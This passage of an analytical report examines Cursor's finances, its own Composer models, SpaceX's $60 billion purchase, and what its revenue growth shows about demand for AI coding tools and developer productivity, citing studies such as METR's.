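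Composer, which Cursor released in October 2025, was meant to do that part too. On 5 January 2026, Bao writes, Truell called a staff meeting that employees described as urgent and told them that Cursor had to build its own models. In March a developer found an identifier in Cursor's output showing that Composer ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which Cursor had trained further. According to Amplifying, Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, released in May.

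Because Cursor started from an open model, it avoided the expense of training one from scratch and pays no model developer for each request, though it still pays for the chips. Running its own model can save money because Anthropic's prices include a profit, which Tech Trenches overlooks when it argues that Composer only moves the bill from Anthropic to Cursor's own computers. By Tech Trenches' own figures, Anthropic's gross margin was 40% in 2025, so about 60 cents of each dollar it received covered direct costs. If Cursor had bought everything from Anthropic and then moved half of the work to models it could run as efficiently, its direct costs would have fallen from $1.23 to about 98 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving a slightly positive margin.

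Sacra credits Cursor's slight gross profit in April 2026 to Composer, its own model, and to sending more requests to cheaper models. Companies usually count the cost of training a model as a research expense, so it would not appear in this margin. Composer has not replaced the leading models. The *cursor's warchest* essay says that users still turn to Claude for hard problems, which are also the most expensive to serve.

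After SpaceX took over Cursor, OpenAI stopped supplying it, saying it could not trust Elon Musk's company to follow its terms of service, according to the job-search site Simplify's summary of a Wired report from 3 September. OpenAI had been an early investor in Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and had once tried to buy the company. Cursor had been among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion in annualized revenue from it. That would equal a quarter of Cursor's own annualized revenue in May, on Sacra's estimate.

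Anthropic had made such a cutoff before, when it withdrew its models from Windsurf, another AI coding startup, while Windsurf was in talks about a sale. But Anthropic has more to lose from a dispute with Cursor's new owner than OpenAI did. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, under contracts that either company can end with 90 days' notice.

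## What the growth shows about demand for AI coding

Investors and analysts have used Cursor's growth to argue that people will pay for AI coding, that they will pay its full cost, that Cursor will keep its customers, and that AI makes programmers more productive. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a developer could pay $20 for a service that costs $80 to provide, switch to a rival's product a month later, and work no faster with either.

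### Willingness to pay

Cursor's investors risked large sums on the demand being real. The Decoder's *Cursor's valuation has almost tripled in the last five months* reports that Accel and Andreessen Horowitz, venture-capital firms that already owned shares, invested again in the November 2025 round. By April 2026 Andreessen Horowitz expected to co-lead another round at a valuation of more than $50 billion, and Thrive Capital planned to join it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. The firms' judgement carries some weight because they were risking money, but firms that already hold shares also gain on paper when a new round sets a higher price.

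Carta had less at stake. Its head of research argues in Walker (2025), *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*, that Cursor changed what investors count as great growth, so large funds lost interest in companies that were merely growing well. Walker adds that growth this fast "completely overwhelms any concerns about margin, profitability, etc." These claims describe investors' behavior and are a reason to look for evidence of demand other than investors' enthusiasm.

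Rival products provide some evidence of demand for AI coding. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (Asplund) gives figures for GitHub Copilot and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that gives a figure for Claude Code.

| Date | Product | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | GitHub Copilot | $400 million |
| November 2024 | Cursor | $65 million |
| January 2026 | Codex | $1 billion |
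| February 2026 | Cursor | $2 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | Claude Code | over $2.5 billion |

Copilot and Cursor together had about $465 million in annualized revenue in November 2024. Roughly 15 months later, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code had about $5.5 billion, twelve times as much, even without counting Copilot. Cursor therefore can't have grown mainly by taking Copilot's customers, who had been paying only $400 million a year.

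Cursor's usage data count against the view that companies were buying seats to try out AI, or because executives insisted, and that the spending will fade. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study that Cursor ran with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, covering 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Average weekly messages per user rose 44%, and complex requests grew more than simple ones. Cursor has an interest in this result, and some messages are second attempts after a bad answer, but the data still show that people were using what their employers paid for.

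Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's overstates the size of the market because it counts some dollars twice. If a developer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of that to use its models, the two companies' revenues add up to $160, but the developer spent only $100.

The overlap between the two companies' revenue was probably modest. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about $9 billion in annualized revenue, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026), and Cursor had about $1.2 billion. Cursor was then spending $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. If all of that had gone to Anthropic, about $1.5 billion of Anthropic's revenue would have come from Cursor, and customers would have spent $8.7 billion on the two companies, rather than the $10.2 billion their revenues add up to. The real overlap was smaller, since Cursor had other suppliers. The table above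 should largely avoid this double counting, because Anthropic sells Claude Code directly and Cursor's payments for models presumably fall elsewhere in Anthropic's revenue.

### Paying the full cost

Selling below cost attracts customers who would leave if the price covered the cost. Suppose a coding agent costs $80 a month per user to provide, and ten developers would pay at most $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $100 a month for it. At $20, nine subscribe and pay a total of $180 a month for a service that costs $720 to provide. At $80, only three subscribe.

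In this example, the low price triples the number of customers but doesn't raise revenue, since three customers paying $80 would bring in $240. The result could be the opposite with different buyers. It also depends on competitors, because hardly anyone will pay $80 if another company still sells a similar agent for $20. Revenue earned below cost shows what people will pay at that price, but it is weak evidence of how many would stay at a higher one.

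Like Cursor, Anthropic charged too little. In an internal analysis that Forbes obtained, Cursor estimated that a subscriber to Anthropic's $200 Claude Code plan could use up to $2,000 worth of computing a month in 2025. By early 2026 the maximum was about $5,000, according to a person who had seen such analyses (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays both figures). Cursor's $200 plan included $400 of model use.

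These figures are maximums, and the first comes from a competitor. Anthropic loses money only on subscribers whose use costs it more than $200, which is 4% of the $5,000. The estimate may also be too high, because Cursor knows Anthropic's API prices but not what it spends to run its models. If the $5,000 is at API prices and Anthropic's gross margin is around 40%, the heaviest subscribers would cost it about $3,000. That is still fifteen times what they pay, so some of the demand for Claude Code's largest plan must depend on its price.

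In June 2025, Cursor began charging heavy users for what they consumed, and its annualized revenue still quadrupled by February 2026. This shows that many customers would accept paying for extra use. But customers as a whole weren't covering the direct costs of serving them, since Cursor's gross margin stayed negative into early 2026. Revenue was still rising fast when the margin turned slightly positive that spring, which is better evidence that customers would pay enough to cover those direct costs, though not necessarily Cursor's other costs.

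Anthropic's accounts suggest that buyers can cover more than that. The company had positive adjusted operating income in the second quarter of 2026, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. But the accounts include all of Anthropic's business, and profits from companies that pay API prices can make up for losses on subscriptions. Cursor was one of those companies, so its payments may have helped fund its main rival's low prices.

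### Claude Code and Cursor's customers

Anthropic opened Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. It runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and developers can give it a whole task instead of editing the code alongside it. Asplund says Claude Code's revenue passed Cursor's late that year, and attributes Claude Code's rise to this way of working and to Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025.

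It is uncertain exactly when Claude Code's revenue passed Cursor's. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's revenue had more than doubled since the start of 2026, so it began the year at about $1.25 billion or less. Estimates for Cursor at the start of the year range from $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion, so the two were close to level then, and Claude Code was clearly ahead six weeks later.

Cursor's revenue still doubled between November and February, while Claude Code was overtaking it, and doubled again by May, according to Sacra's estimate. The market was growing fast enough for both products, which is the strongest reason to think Cursor could keep its position. But revenue can grow even as customers leave. If a tenth of customers cancel and the rest spend a third more, revenue rises by a fifth. The Decoder notes that contracts with large companies take longer to win but are much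 harder to lose, and these made up a growing part of Cursor's business.

*Anthropic* (2026), by the private-company data provider PitchBook, credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding and argues that its place in customers' testing and compliance systems makes it hard to replace. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces the 54% to a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and describes it as Anthropic's share of spending on AI models for coding. That share could include spending by companies that used Anthropic's models through Cursor, so it is a poor measure of Claude Code's lead.

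Customers seem to switch to the best model. The technology analyst Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models seem key to growth. If that is right, revenue is evidence of AI progress, because customers spend more when models improve. But the 80% figure is weaker support for this than it looks, because customers who replace an old model with a new one at a similar price would produce the same figure without spending more.

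Cursor's ability to keep customers depends on offering new models as soon as they appear, and other companies make most of them. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor in September 2026 showed the risk of relying on those companies. Anthropic has a milder version of the problem, since its customers can also leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

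### The SpaceX purchase

Cursor's leaders had wanted to stay independent. They turned down two approaches from OpenAI, and Microsoft considered a bid but never made one, according to Quartz. In April 2026 Cursor was arranging to raise $2 billion from investors. By then it was training its newest model on tens of thousands of chips rented from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX had taken over in February.

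On 21 April SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay it $10 billion for their joint work. In June, days after its own shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) describes the aim as a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Google's Jules. SpaceX paid in shares, and its market value had roughly doubled since April to $2.64 trillion, so the $60 billion price was little more than 2% of its value, down from about 5%.

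One way to compare the price with earlier valuations is to divide each by Cursor's annualized revenue at the time.

| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $2.5 billion | $100 million | 25 |
| June 2025 | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026 (SpaceX option) | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
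| June 2026 (SpaceX purchase) | $60 billion | $2.6 billion to $4 billion | 15 to 23 |

Cursor's valuation stayed between 20 and 30 times its revenue through 2025, even as reports of negative margins came out. The valuation rose about twelvefold that year, mostly because revenue rose tenfold. The valuations therefore add little evidence of demand beyond the revenue figures.

The price had been fixed in April and revenue then grew, so the lower multiple in June 2026 does not mean that SpaceX had become more cautious. The top of the range, 23, is doubtful because it rests on a figure that may cover only sales to businesses. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reports $2.6 billion in "annualised business revenue". If that excludes other sales, and businesses still supplied about 60% of the total, Cursor's whole revenue was about $4.3 billion,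 close to Sacra's estimate of $4 billion.

PitchBook's analyst had doubts about the deal from the start. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, Granda (2026) calls a price of 30 times revenue "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool with real momentum among large companies. Granda's main objection was that SpaceX would not need to pay an outside team to train a model if its own models were competitive. Granda also warned that Cursor's greatest strength was letting customers choose among models, and that SpaceX would presumably drive some away by pushing them towards its own model, Grok. Customers soon lost some of that choice for a different reason, when OpenAI withdrew its models.

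Cursor's leaders may have sold because they doubted they could keep customers while buying models from competitors, or simply because the offer was twice the company's valuation five months earlier. Either way, they gave up the independence they had protected from OpenAI and the chance to show that Cursor could keep its customers on its own.

### Whether programmers became more productive

The best-known test of Cursor's effect on productivity found that it slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the test for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects,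 averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The result comes from developers who knew their projects extremely well. The projects had high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still be useful in many other settings. For judging demand, these limits matter less than the gap between how fast the developers thought they were and how fast they were, because people who think they are 20% faster will renew a subscription even if they are 19% slower.

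METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports a different picture:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

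Both later intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed tasks where AI was likely to help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this with a reanalysis that found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

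Studies of whole projects test whether faster individual tasks lead to more software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It compared changes in the two groups over the same months to remove trends that affected both. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that checks code for problems rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by about 42%, and both increases lasted.

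More complex code slows later work, but He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the initial gain. They think it likely that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. They couldn't check this directly, because they identified users by a settings file that stays in a project even after people stop using the editor. If they are right, developers on many projects were trying Cursor and giving it up in the same months that its revenue was multiplying.

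Companies may have done better with Cursor's agent. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes an analysis by Sarkar, who later worked with Cursor on its usage study. Organizations that made the agent the default merged 39% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. They did not undo significantly more of these changes. But the comparison covered only 24 organizations with the agent and eight without, and a team can merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

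*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and covered Copilot, Claude and Codex, but not Cursor. Developers who adopted every kind of tool, from autocompletion to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of code changes but published only 30% more releases of finished software. Releases grew less because people still had to review the code and decide what to ship. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared but their total use did not rise. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is probably much of what Cursor's business customers produce.

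Cursor's revenue doesn't show whether its tools make developers 2% or 50% more productive, because even a small gain is worth the price of a subscription. For a developer paid $50 an hour, the $20-a-month Pro plan equals 24 minutes' pay, so someone who works 160 hours a month recovers the price by getting 0.25% more done. Even $2,000 a year, roughly the most Cursor was earning per customer in early 2026, equals 40 hours' pay, or 2% of a working year.

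People also pay for AI tools for reasons other than getting more done, so a tool that makes work less tiring can sell very well without making it any faster. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because answers varied enormously and because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit of faster work. One developer in METR's experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.
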